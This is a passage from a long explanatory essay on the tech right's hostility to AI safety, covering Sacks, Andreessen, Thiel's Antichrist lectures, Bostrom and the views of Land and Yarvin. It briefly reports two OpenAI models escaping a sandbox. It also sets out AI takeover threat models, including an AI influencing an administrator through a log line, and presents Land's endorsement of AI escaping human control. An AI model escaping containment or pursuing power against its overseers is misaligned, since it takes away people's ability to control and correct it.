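Sacks later gave a different explanation. In June 2026 he blamed the damage to public trust on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would destroy jobs on a huge scale. This is more plausible because it matches what people say they fear. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned that the company was gambling with people's lives, Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

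Wealthy donors can fund true warnings as well as false ones, so their funding doesn't show whether the risk exists. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) asks whether people with no financial stake also believe in the risk. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Hinton gave up a job at Google to warn people. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions as well.

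AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, grew out of the rationalist community and has taken money from effective altruists. Sacks could cite this against the survey, and it is a reason to read the questions closely, but the respondents were not the group's grantees. The former employees are harder to dismiss because they had a financial interest in keeping quiet. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, is not worried. He also runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander notes, so anyone who discounts opinions because of financial interests has to discount his too.

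### Do safety rules protect big companies?

People can argue that AI safety rules lead to regulatory capture and still accept that the risk is real. Andreessen borrowed the argument from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 described how two groups supported bans on selling alcohol. Baptists sincerely thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers wanted legal sellers out of the way so they could sell more. In Andreessen's account of AI, the Baptists are the people who honestly fear it, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from rules their rivals could not afford. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually won, even when the Baptists were right.

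His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to prevent another banking crisis. He argued that the biggest banks helped shape the law and are now much bigger than they were in 2008. They are bigger, but some of that growth came two years before the law, when JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo bought failing rivals during the crisis. His account of how capture works is stronger, since the cost of following a rule is harder for a small company to bear.

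Vance made the same case as vice president. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that at a summit in Paris in February 2025, he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) adds that Sacks held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks was combining two arguments, because "fear-mongering" implies both that the danger is false and that the rules are harmful.

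California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would have required almost nothing of a startup with twenty employees. SB 1047's cost threshold spared startups. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its heaviest duties only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York's governor agreed to the same revenue threshold for the RAISE Act in December 2025.

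The large companies' opposition to SB 1047 also fits poorly with the capture theory, which predicts that the bill would have protected them. They may have hoped for a weaker federal law that they could influence more easily. That would be a different kind of capture, but it would also mean that SB 1047 did not serve their interests.

The argument is stronger in other cases. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, as first passed, covered developers of every size and gave only partial relief to small businesses that used such systems. The law came out of AI ethics and had little to do with existential risk, but a startup founder reading about a "regulatory frenzy" would have no reason to care which movement had written which bill. Exempting small companies also does not settle the dispute over open models, because startups often build on models that larger companies give away.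 A rule that discouraged Meta from releasing one could hurt startups even if it exempted them.

Capture is a more serious danger when the industry helps run the regulator. By August 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supported a body for AI like FINRA, the private organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks attacked the idea on his podcast, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). The same month he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licenses. Kahn replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation gives both men some support. Regulators have to certify planes before manufacturers can sell them, and people fly partly because of this, but very few new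 companies make airliners. A body that leading AI companies funded and staffed could easily set standards that suited them.

Alexander's evidence about motives is less useful here than it was against the theory that the alarm was funded. He shows that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligent AI with Yudkowsky in October 2013, years before Anthropic existed and at a time when Amodei had no job in technology. This makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the fear to protect the company. But a sincere founder can still propose rules that happen to help his own business, and checking whether he has done so requires reading the rules.

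Sacks invests in AI startups, so he benefits if the government leaves them alone. His investment firm has stakes in the coding startup Replit and the weapons maker Anduril, according to the Revolving Door Project. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* mocked him for worrying about everyone's regulatory capture except his own. His investments don't make him wrong about rules that favor Anthropic.

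### The race with China

Andreessen ended his 2023 essay with the AI risk he took most seriously, which was that China would lead the world in the technology. He wrote that China's Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread this system of control to every country that uses Chinese networks, loans or apps. He wanted the United States to develop AI as fast as it could, and compared this to Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union.

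This argument concerns the proposed remedy for AI's risks, and Trump shared it despite his own fears of AI. Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". By January 2026, Sacks was warning that pessimism alone might be enough to make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

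The argument depends on three assumptions. The first two, that leadership in AI will bring lasting power over other countries and that China would keep going if the United States slowed down, are reasonable guesses. The third is that safety rules would slow the United States enough to lose its lead, which depends entirely on the rule. The pause letter called for a pause of at least six months, while Biden's reporting requirement reportedly took one company a day's work a year. Critics on the tech right tend to use objections to the pause against the reporting requirement too, even though they don't apply to it.

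The argument for racing China assumes that losing would be worse than anything that might go wrong in the race, and this is its hardest assumption to defend. It is easy to believe if AI stays under its developers' control, because losing would then give a dictatorship the better tool. But if developers may lose control, an American system that escapes is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and a race makes both more likely. So the argument depends on denying that risk more than it seems to. People can find AI frightening and still want to race, but only if they think the main danger is who will use it.

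AI safety advocates usually answer that the competitors should agree to slow down together. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei already worried that an "arms race" would push safety aside. Alexander says that a policy adviser Amodei hired there proposed a coalition of laboratories that would later work with an international body modelled on NATO. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Governments would probably ask something similar, with good reason, because a country that kept its promise while its rival cheated would be worse off than if it had never signed. An agreement therefore needs some way to detect cheating. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked for help with tools for slowing down, which suggests that they did not think the existing ones were good enough.

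Open models also pose a difficulty for the tech right. Andreessen and Sacks both favor them, but Chinese engineers can download them on the day of release. Sacks praised open models in August 2025 for offering 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. Supporting them can be defended as a way to get the rest of the world to build on American technology, but it is still an odd policy for anyone who thinks a narrow lead over China will decide the century.

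### Would preventing catastrophe need a police state?

Andreessen agreed that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. Besides China, this was the only commonly cited danger of AI that he accepted. But he thought banning AI to prevent it would be worse, and preferred to enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism and to use AI for defense. Anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and published code, he argued, so a government could stop it only by watching every computer in the world and sending "jackbooted thugs" to seize the chips. He thought that would leave no free society to protect. Thiel has since made a religious version of this argument.

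His alternative works well for fraud and fairly well for hacking, but badly for a biological weapon, because prosecuting the person who releases one does not help the people it killed. Defensive AI might help, but only if defenders can move as fast as attackers, and making vaccines takes longer than spreading a disease.

Andreessen also exaggerates the enforcement that most AI safety advocates have proposed. Training one of the most powerful models takes thousands of specialized chips, made by very few companies, in data centers that use as much electricity as a town. A government can inspect those data centers without searching anyone's laptop, which is why Biden's order and the California law both used a threshold of computing power. But his fear is a reasonable worry about where a permanent ban would lead, because the threshold will not work forever. As methods improve, developers can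 reach the same ability with less computation, so a government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would have to watch more and more machines.

He also feared controls on speech. He argued that social media companies had begun by removing plainly illegal material, and that governments and activists had then pressed them to remove ever more. He expected the same to happen with "AI alignment", which he took to mean efforts to stop AI from producing hate speech and misinformation. He warned that AI was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decided what it could say would have enormous power.

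Andreessen also misused the word "alignment", which researchers concerned about losing control of AI had popularized years earlier to mean making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. The confusion was easy to make because companies use the same training methods to stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas and to stop it from telling offensive jokes. It mattered politically because a reader who accepted Andreessen's definition would take any request for safer AI as a request for censorship, and Trump was campaigning on that complaint by the end of 2023.

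Sacks returned to the subject in June 2026. He had left his White House post in March but co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, which also included Andreessen, according to the Revolving Door Project. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time tax, payable in shares, that would give the public half of the largest AI companies. In a reply quoted in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026), Sacks wrote that the heads of AI companies had terrified people, and that now even conservatives liked the idea of taking the companies over. He warned that a government that owned AI could rewrite history, spy on Americans and make public benefits depend on approved behavior, and that the country might beat China but end up with a "CCP-style social credit system" of its own.

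Sacks's chain began with the fear of losing jobs. New Kerala's *David Sacks Warns Government AI Control Could Create 'CCP-Style Social Credit System'* (2026) quotes him saying he did not believe the predictions of mass unemployment. Sanders argued that AI companies had built their products from humanity's collective knowledge and should share the wealth. His bill's main purpose was to distribute money, though it would also have let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans. The episode is therefore better evidence that economic fear invites state ownership than that AI safety does.

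Trump, like Sanders, was interested in public ownership. Hours after Sacks's post, he told reporters that he was discussing a "partnership" in which the public might receive pieces of the AI companies. Altman had first suggested government shareholdings to Trump in early 2025, according to reporting that Ma cites. Trump wanted a share of the profits and Altman was willing to offer it, so they had arrived at a mild version of what Sacks feared without any help from the AI safety movement.

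The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticized both sides. He wants much more work on AI safety, but in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he argues that exaggerated talk of imminent superintelligence made the AI companies far more powerful than they deserved to be, and that the government eventually believed the talk and tried to seize the technology. Marcus concedes a good deal to Sacks here. People who warn about a very powerful technology do tell governments that it is worth having, whether or not they mean to.

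But Marcus did not accept Sacks's conclusion. In a reply on X, he asked whether unelected private companies did not already have the power to censor, watch and control citizens. He added that the government was already punishing companies that refused to let it use their systems for surveillance. If he is right, keeping the state from owning AI companies will not be enough to prevent what Sacks fears, because officials can also put pressure on private companies. Preventing it would take legal limits on what officials may demand and what companies may do with the information they hold, which are also a form of regulation.

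## Why does Peter Thiel, once a patron of AI safety, now call it a road to tyranny?

Peter Thiel also fears that a state will use the danger of AI as an excuse to take control, but he puts this in religious terms. In private lectures in 2025, he described leading AI safety advocates as helpers of the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule the world shortly before it ends. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute Thiel had once helped fund.

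### What Thiel gave and when he stopped

Thiel started funding the institute in 2005, when it was still called the Singularity Institute, according to a book about Sam Altman quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. The next year, he and the institute joined the inventor Ray Kurzweil in starting the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford that became a regular meeting place for futurists and AI researchers. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a longevity website, lists two of Thiel's early gifts, $100,000 in matching funds in February 2006 and half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. He also joined the institute's advisory board.

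The institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. Later donors gave far more, including nearly $15 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $5 million from Vitalik Buterin. But Thiel's first gifts arrived before LessWrong existed, when few other rich people had heard of AI safety, so they probably mattered more than their size suggests.

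Thiel's foundation had almost certainly stopped giving to MIRI before 2015, years before ChatGPT, the pause letter or any serious attempt to regulate AI. An older version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* ranks everyone who had given since 2015 by the total of all their gifts, including earlier ones. The foundation's total would have put it third, but it is not listed.

Thiel gave his own explanation to the podcaster Joe Rogan in August 2024. He remembered the institute's people as wanting to build a superhuman AI and make sure it was friendly. Around 2015 he noticed that they no longer seemed to be working hard to build one and had become gloomy about the outcome. He thought they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites, and took as confirmation an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky said humanity was very unlikely to solve the problem and should at least try to die with dignity.

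The dates fit this account, and Yudkowsky did become much more pessimistic. But he had already moved from trying to build a superhuman mind to worrying about it before Thiel's first gift. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places his *Creating Friendly AI*, about making such a mind safe, before that gift. He later lost hope that his own institute could solve the problem in time, so he began asking governments to stop everyone from building one.

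Thiel's objection had also broadened by then. On Conversations with Tyler (2024), he argued against both rationalism and Calvinism, and said that people who worry about existential risks overlook one of them, a totalitarian world government.

### The San Francisco lectures

Thiel developed that idea in four lectures at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club in September and October 2025. The organizer was the ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity among technology workers, and the talks were off the record, as Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) reported beforehand. Recordings leaked within days of the last one. The lectures ramble, and Thiel did not set out his argument in order, but with his interviews and older writing it runs roughly like this:

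1. Outside computing, technological progress has slowed badly since about 1970. Thiel's favorite example is travel, which kept getting faster for centuries and then slowed down when airlines retired Concorde in 2003.
2. AI is the main exception. Without it, he said in 2025, "there's just nothing going on."
3. When an economy stops growing, one person can gain only if another loses. Politics turns into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and rulers become harsher.
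4. Science has also given people the means to destroy civilization, so their fear of it is reasonable.
5. Frightened people will accept a government strong enough to control dangerous technology. No single country can control it everywhere, so the government they accept will be a world government. It will promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.
6. This government would stop science and would have no rivals. Thiel identifies it, or the person who takes charge of it, with the Antichrist.

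The Catholic Herald (2026) explains the sixth step in a sympathetic account. It says Thiel expects new technology to keep upsetting the balance of power, so that no single government can rule everyone. If fear stops people inventing things, the upsets stop too, and one power can slowly absorb the rest. On this view, technological competition protects people from tyranny even when the technology is dangerous.

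The first step has respectable support from economists such as Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen, who have argued that most progress since the 1970s has been slower than in the century before. The third step is much weaker. Slow growth may make politics nastier, but it is a poor predictor of which countries lose their freedom. Japan has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and is still a democracy, while China became rich at record speed under a single party that remains in power.

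Thiel believes that part of the world state already exists. He told his audience that governments had built "an incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture", and complained that it had become difficult to hide one's money. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, which quotes the passage from a transcript, also reports him conceding that companies such as PayPal and Palantir, both of which he co-founded, get "partially co-opted". That is an understatement for Palantir, which gets much of its business from governments. None of this machinery involves AI, because Thiel was already worried about world government before AI safety became his newest example of it.

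### The "legionnaires"

In his second lecture, Thiel called Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*. He claims that these people frighten the public into demanding global controls, which somebody worse will then use, even if they don't intend this or know that it is happening.

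Thiel was not consistent about this. In the opening lecture he had said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". That makes the two of them models for the tyrant himself. He has also said that the Antichrist would probably appear as a great philanthropist and an effective altruist.

The phrase "all science" doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who came to the subject as a transhumanist and wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. Thunberg campaigns against fossil fuels and is not a figure in AI safety. Thiel's decision to list her makes sense only if he objects to anyone who responds to a global danger by calling for global limits.

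Accounts disagree about whether Thiel also named Marc Andreessen as a possible lesser antichrist. Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, reports that Thiel named him along with Thunberg and Yudkowsky, but Michaelson was relying on another outlet's account of the tapes. Reason had the recordings and The Nerd Reich had transcripts as well, and neither mentions Andreessen. Andreessen also fits Thiel's argument badly, since he opposes any slowing of AI. Michaelson most likely misunderstood a passing remark.

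### Why would tyranny be worse than catastrophe?

Thiel does not dismiss talk of catastrophe as science fiction. In an interview for Stanford's Hoover Institution, he said that nuclear weapons could "rain down fire and brimstone and destroy the world", and thought it strange that people did not connect this with the Bible. Elsewhere he has said that apocalyptic fears about AI deserve to be taken seriously. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* lists runaway AI among the threats he treats as real, and says he considers the Antichrist "even more dangerous".

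It isn't obvious why anyone should fear a world state more than extinction, since extinction is irreversible and humanity has outlived every tyranny so far. The best case for Thiel's ranking is that a world state could last longer. Earlier tyrannies fell because they lost wars, dropped behind richer neighbors, or could not stop their people from leaving. A world government would have no neighbors to fight or compete with, and its people would have nowhere else to go. A Christian can add that a false messiah endangers souls as well as lives, and that in the biblical story his reign ends in Armageddon, so people who choose him to avoid catastrophe would suffer it anyway.

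For everyone else, the ranking depends on how likely each outcome is, so Thiel's modest estimate of AI's importance matters a great deal. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that AI was probably about as important as the internet of the late 1990s. Such a technology is unlikely to kill everyone, so it is easy to worry more about the government that regulates it. But Thiel also told Douthat he was not sure that AI would be enough to end the stagnation. If he is right, restricting AI would do less harm than his argument requires. If AI turns out to be far more powerful than he thinks, both stopping it and losing control of it would do more harm.

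### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Of the three people on Thiel's list, Bostrom comes closest to the description. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or gray (mixed), but the urn might also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys any civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, a few would use one, and no police force could catch all of them beforehand.

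Bostrom concluded that a world in this position could save itself only if it policed individuals extremely effectively and had a government, or something like one, that could make all countries cooperate. He sketched a system of policing in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would watch the pictures, and human officers would check anything suspicious. Thiel therefore had a real example of an AI safety thinker who had considered watching the entire human race.

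But Bostrom's argument was conditional. He did not claim to know that the urn contained a black ball, and he said that universal surveillance and world government could themselves lead to lasting tyranny. He also thought that giving up technological progress in general would be unrealistic and enormously harmful, which is close to Thiel's view. Thiel told Cowen that people overlook the risk of a permanent global dictatorship, but Bostrom had long counted it as an existential risk.

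Bostrom and Thiel disagree about whether a free society should ever build such a system. Bostrom thinks some inventions could make it necessary. Thiel would presumably reply that officials always believe they face such an invention, and that a government would never give these powers back. This is a serious objection to building the system early, as a precaution, but it does not answer the case of the homemade bomb, where refusing to watch people means accepting that some of them will set bombs off. Reason reports that Thiel declined to offer a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told his listeners to think for themselves, which leaves no way to tell which safety rules he would accept.

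### What theologians and Yudkowsky replied

Thiel quotes "peace and safety" as the Antichrist's slogan, but Michaelson points out that in Paul's letter it is what complacent people say just before destruction surprises them. Paul praises the believers who stay awake and expect it. On that reading, someone who warns that AI may kill everyone is closer to Paul's watchful believers than to the Antichrist, and an investor who tells people not to worry is closer to the complacent. Michaelson also notes that Christians have been calling their political enemies the Antichrist for centuries, as Martin Luther did with the papacy.

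Other critics object to the idea of the katechon, the force that holds back the Antichrist in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel calls the United States the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, because it is powerful enough to resist a world state or become one. He took much of this from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. He found Schmitt through Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian who is very critical of Schmitt. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) traces the idea to archaic religion and does not want Christians to rely on a political protector. He says René Girard, the Stanford scholar who influenced Thiel most, thought sincere faith was restraint enough. The theologian Michael Christensen writes in a piece published by USC Dornsife that Paul never explained what the restraining force was.

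These are good objections to Thiel's reading of the Bible, which he cites constantly. They weaken his political argument less, because an atheist could also worry that emergency powers will outlast the emergency.

Yudkowsky responded only to Thiel's theology. In a statement that Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) reprints, he said he understood that authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's views incompatible with conventional Christian belief. Scott Alexander replied with a mock commentary on Revelation for Astral Codex Ten, in which he jokingly interpreted the verse where the Beast makes an image speak as a sign that the Beast was an AI company.

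A better answer is that Yudkowsky proposes a treaty on one technology, not a world state. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that countries should end the race to superintelligence "by international treaty, reining in all the companies simultaneously". The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and sends inspectors into its members' factories, yet those members still set their own taxes, run their own police and elections, and sometimes go to war with one another. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, makes the same point about climate agreements, which set targets that national legislatures and courts carry out and voters can reject.

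Thiel could reply that a treaty countries can leave is not enough if, as Yudkowsky believes, one country with a superhuman AI could doom the rest. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Yudkowsky accepts this, which is why he wants governments to be ready to bomb data centers outside the agreement. An AI treaty would therefore have to be tougher than most arms control, and the inspections might have to reach further as training becomes cheaper. Even so, the countries enforcing the ban would still be independent, with their own armies and elections. Thiel needs to explain how they would become one government, and for that he relies mostly on prophecy.

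Thiel's best evidence weakens his claim that AI safety leads to tyranny. He complains that nobody can design a small nuclear reactor and build it in Argentina, because regulators there will defer to American ones. If so, regulation has held back a technology around the world for decades without requiring or producing a world government.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. This raises a question about Thiel's motives, but he probably means what he says, since he has studied Girard for decades and was complaining about stagnation long before the current rules on AI. Even so, calling opponents servants of the Antichrist, even unwitting ones, makes it very hard to discuss whether a particular rule is any good.

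### Rome and Pope Leo

In March 2026 Thiel took his Antichrist lectures to Rome, a few steps from the Vatican. Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous", according to *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026). Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, asked in the title of an essay whether Thiel should be burned at the stake (The Nerd Reich, *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*). Pope Leo XIV and a pontifical university in the city also distanced themselves from him, according to *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* (Chua-Eoan, 2026).

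Leo and Thiel had reasons to disagree before that. The pope has warned about the dangers of AI and called for stronger regulation, as RTÉ's *Why is tech bro Peter Thiel talking about the Antichrist?* notes. In San Francisco, Thiel had worried that Vice President Vance, whose Senate campaign he financed, was "too close to the Pope", and hoped the two would quarrel more. He feared a single authority over church and state, which he saw as another route to world government.

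That July, Thiel and his friend Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, a journal that many conservative Catholics read. They argue that Benedict XVI, the pope before Francis, believed he was living in the end times but only hinted at it for decades, and spoke plainly only after he resigned. They think he suspected that the Antichrist was Hans Küng, a liberal theologian and former colleague at Tübingen who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethics for the sake of peace.

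Some of the evidence is solid. Benedict wrote in a 2015 letter that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding", and in 2018 he applied the word to a modern creed that punishes its opponents. The evidence that he suspected Küng is much weaker, chiefly a fictional Antichrist with a Tübingen degree and a hostile essay by one of Benedict's friends. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict altogether. Even if Benedict did suspect Küng, he was worried about Christians losing their faith, not about AI regulation.

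Press coverage made the essay sound more topical than it was. Lichtenberg says it portrays a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes", and adds that recent reporting "suggests" Thiel has extended the argument to Leo, without saying whose. The essay never names Leo or discusses regulation. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people understand and fear.

The essay also seems to conflict with the lectures. In San Francisco, Thiel said the Antichrist "talks about Armageddon nonstop". In First Things, Küng looks suspicious partly because he discouraged Christians from thinking about the end of the world, and Benedict's great mistake was to say too little about it. Thiel could reconcile the two by saying that the Antichrist warns of catastrophe but not of the Antichrist, so that people fear extinction and forget tyranny. That description would not fit AI safety researchers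 who follow Bostrom in counting permanent dictatorship as an existential risk.

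## How much of the hostility comes from neoreaction?

Thiel has known Yarvin for years, but his religious case against AI safety draws on Girard and Schmitt and owes little to Yarvin's writing about AI. Other members of the tech right have borrowed from neoreaction more openly. But the two main neoreactionary writers contradict each other on AI, so it is hard to show that neoreaction is the source of the tech right's hostility, as critics often claim. Nick Land expects machine intelligence to escape human control and does not want it stopped. Yarvin thinks it could never become powerful enough to need stopping. Most of the arguments that investors and officials use against AI safety come from neither writer.

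### Land on capitalism and AI

In the 1990s Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in England, where he and a circle of students and artists mixed French theory with science fiction and rave music. He left academia after a breakdown and later moved to Shanghai, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker report reprinted by the site Kritik Bakis. His politics have since moved from the far left to the far right, but his main idea has hardly changed.

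In his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues that capitalism is a feedback loop in which each round of growth speeds up the next. Trade pays for better machines, and better machines produce more to trade. Land thinks the only purpose of this loop is its own growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. In 1993 he had described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence. In plainer terms, he claims that markets already gather information and improve their own tools with nobody in charge, so a superhuman AI would be the next stage of a centuries-old process.

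If capitalism is a kind of AI, restraining one means restraining the other. In an interview with Land, the philosopher Vincent Lê suggested that social democracy, fascism and communism were all attempts to build a "friendly AI", an older name for a safe one. Land agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous" (Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*). Land had made a specifically neoreactionary argument against AI safety years earlier, using Yarvin's term "the Cathedral" for the universities, newspapers and officials who Yarvin believes really govern. In a 2013 blog post quoted in Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Land wrote that anyone imagining what it would take to prevent a runaway technological takeoff would be imagining the Cathedral.

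Land and AI safety researchers disagree most directly about cooperation between rivals. Land told Lê that capitalism began in northern Italy because the city-states there could not agree. An engineer with a new weapon could take it from one city to another, so a city that refused it risked facing it in war. People in AI safety describe the race between AI companies in much the same way, and many want governments to end it by agreement. Land sees such an agreement as the danger. "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander that discussed Land, gave a similar account of ruinous competition, but Alexander hoped humanity would defeat that competition.

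Land also rejects a standard premise of AI safety, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. On this view, a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips, but it would still seek survival, resources and more intelligence because these help with nearly any goal. Land agrees that AI would seek these things, and cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who called them AI's basic drives (d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*). But he thinks these drives are the only goals that will last, since a mind devoted to becoming more intelligent will beat one that holds back to serve another goal.

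On his blog, Xenosystems, Nick Land asked readers to imagine Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land thought that refusing the pill meant trusting one's present opinions over those of a better mind. But Gandhi would have good reason to refuse, because the pill might turn him into a very clever man who enjoyed killing, which would be a disaster by every standard he now holds. Land's argument about competition is stronger. If many AIs compete, the ones that seek power hardest may well win. AI safety researchers often make the same prediction, and it is one of their reasons for wanting to slow the AI race.

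Land gives people no reason to want the outcome he predicts. At a party in San Francisco in early 2026, the musician Grimes asked him whether AI could be made to serve human ends or would eat the universe. According to Kritik Bakis, he predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe was more beautiful. In an October 2025 interview for The Spectator, he recommended cooperating with the process rather than resisting it (Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*). Anyone who wants humanity to survive and thinks resistance might still work has no reason to take this advice.

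### Yarvin's case that there is no AI risk

In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, a post from about 2022 on his newsletter Gray Mirror, Yarvin argued that each addition to intelligence helps less than the one before, and that the cleverest living people are already close to the top of the curve. He allowed that an infinitely intelligent machine would be much more useful than they are, but did not think it could take over the world.

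One of Yarvin's reasons is that a machine can influence people only through messages they will accept. Suppose an AI can reach a systems administrator only by leaving a line of text in a server's log. The administrator will ignore the line if it looks strange, however brilliant it is, and will give it less weight than an email from the boss. He concluded that the administrator's mind limits the AI's influence, and that a smarter AI would not raise that limit.

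Yarvin's other reason is that intelligence can't fully make up for ignorance. He borrowed the physicist Richard Feynman's example of guessing the length of the Emperor of China's nose when nobody has seen it. A very clever AI could study the DNA and portraits of the emperor's relatives and guess better than any human, but the emperor's doctor would do better still by measuring the nose with calipers. Yarvin thought hacking was similar. Some servers must have flaws that the right web request would exploit, but he didn't think infinite intelligence would be infinitely better at finding them.

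Yarvin is right that thinking cannot replace measurement, and an AI that set out to design a virus would probably need experiments. But software is a poor example, because much of it is public and a machine can read all of it. One of his readers answered with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a widely used logging program. The flaw had been in public code for about eight years, and it let attackers take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The sandbox escape by two OpenAI models, reported in July 2026, is further evidence against him. He also considered only how clever a single machine might be. A million copies of an AI no smarter than the best programmers, all working at many times human speed, could be dangerous.

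Yarvin was much kinder to AI safety researchers than the tech right has been since. He advised them to keep their grant money and drink beer on the beach, but he did not think any of them were conscious frauds. He saw them as gifted people who needed a mission, and he proposed monarchism. He reasoned that governments are the most powerful organizations and that every effective large organization has one person in charge, so an effective altruist ought to work for an altruistic monarchy.

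This half-joking proof comes after his argument about AI and doesn't support it. Someone who firmly believes in democracy could agree with everything he wrote about diminishing returns. Andreessen would find it harder to agree, because his whole case for AI is that more intelligence improves almost every part of life.

Land and Yarvin first met at the party where Grimes questioned Land, and they did not sound like people directing a government's policy on AI. Yarvin speculated on stage that people might sell their organs once machines had taken all the jobs, and Land reminded him that robots would not need any. When someone asked how the Dark Enlightenment had evolved, Yarvin answered that nobody had a clear idea where the world was going. Land still admired Yarvin's old plan to break the world into small states run as companies, but thought nobody expected it soon, according to VICE's *Sunset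 on the Dark Enlightenment*.

### What e/acc took from Land

Effective accelerationism is the clearest route by which Land's ideas reached people who build and fund AI. A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded the AI hardware startup Extropic (Fortune, 2023). Several dozen well-known people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with the movement, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator (Baker-White, 2023, *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*).

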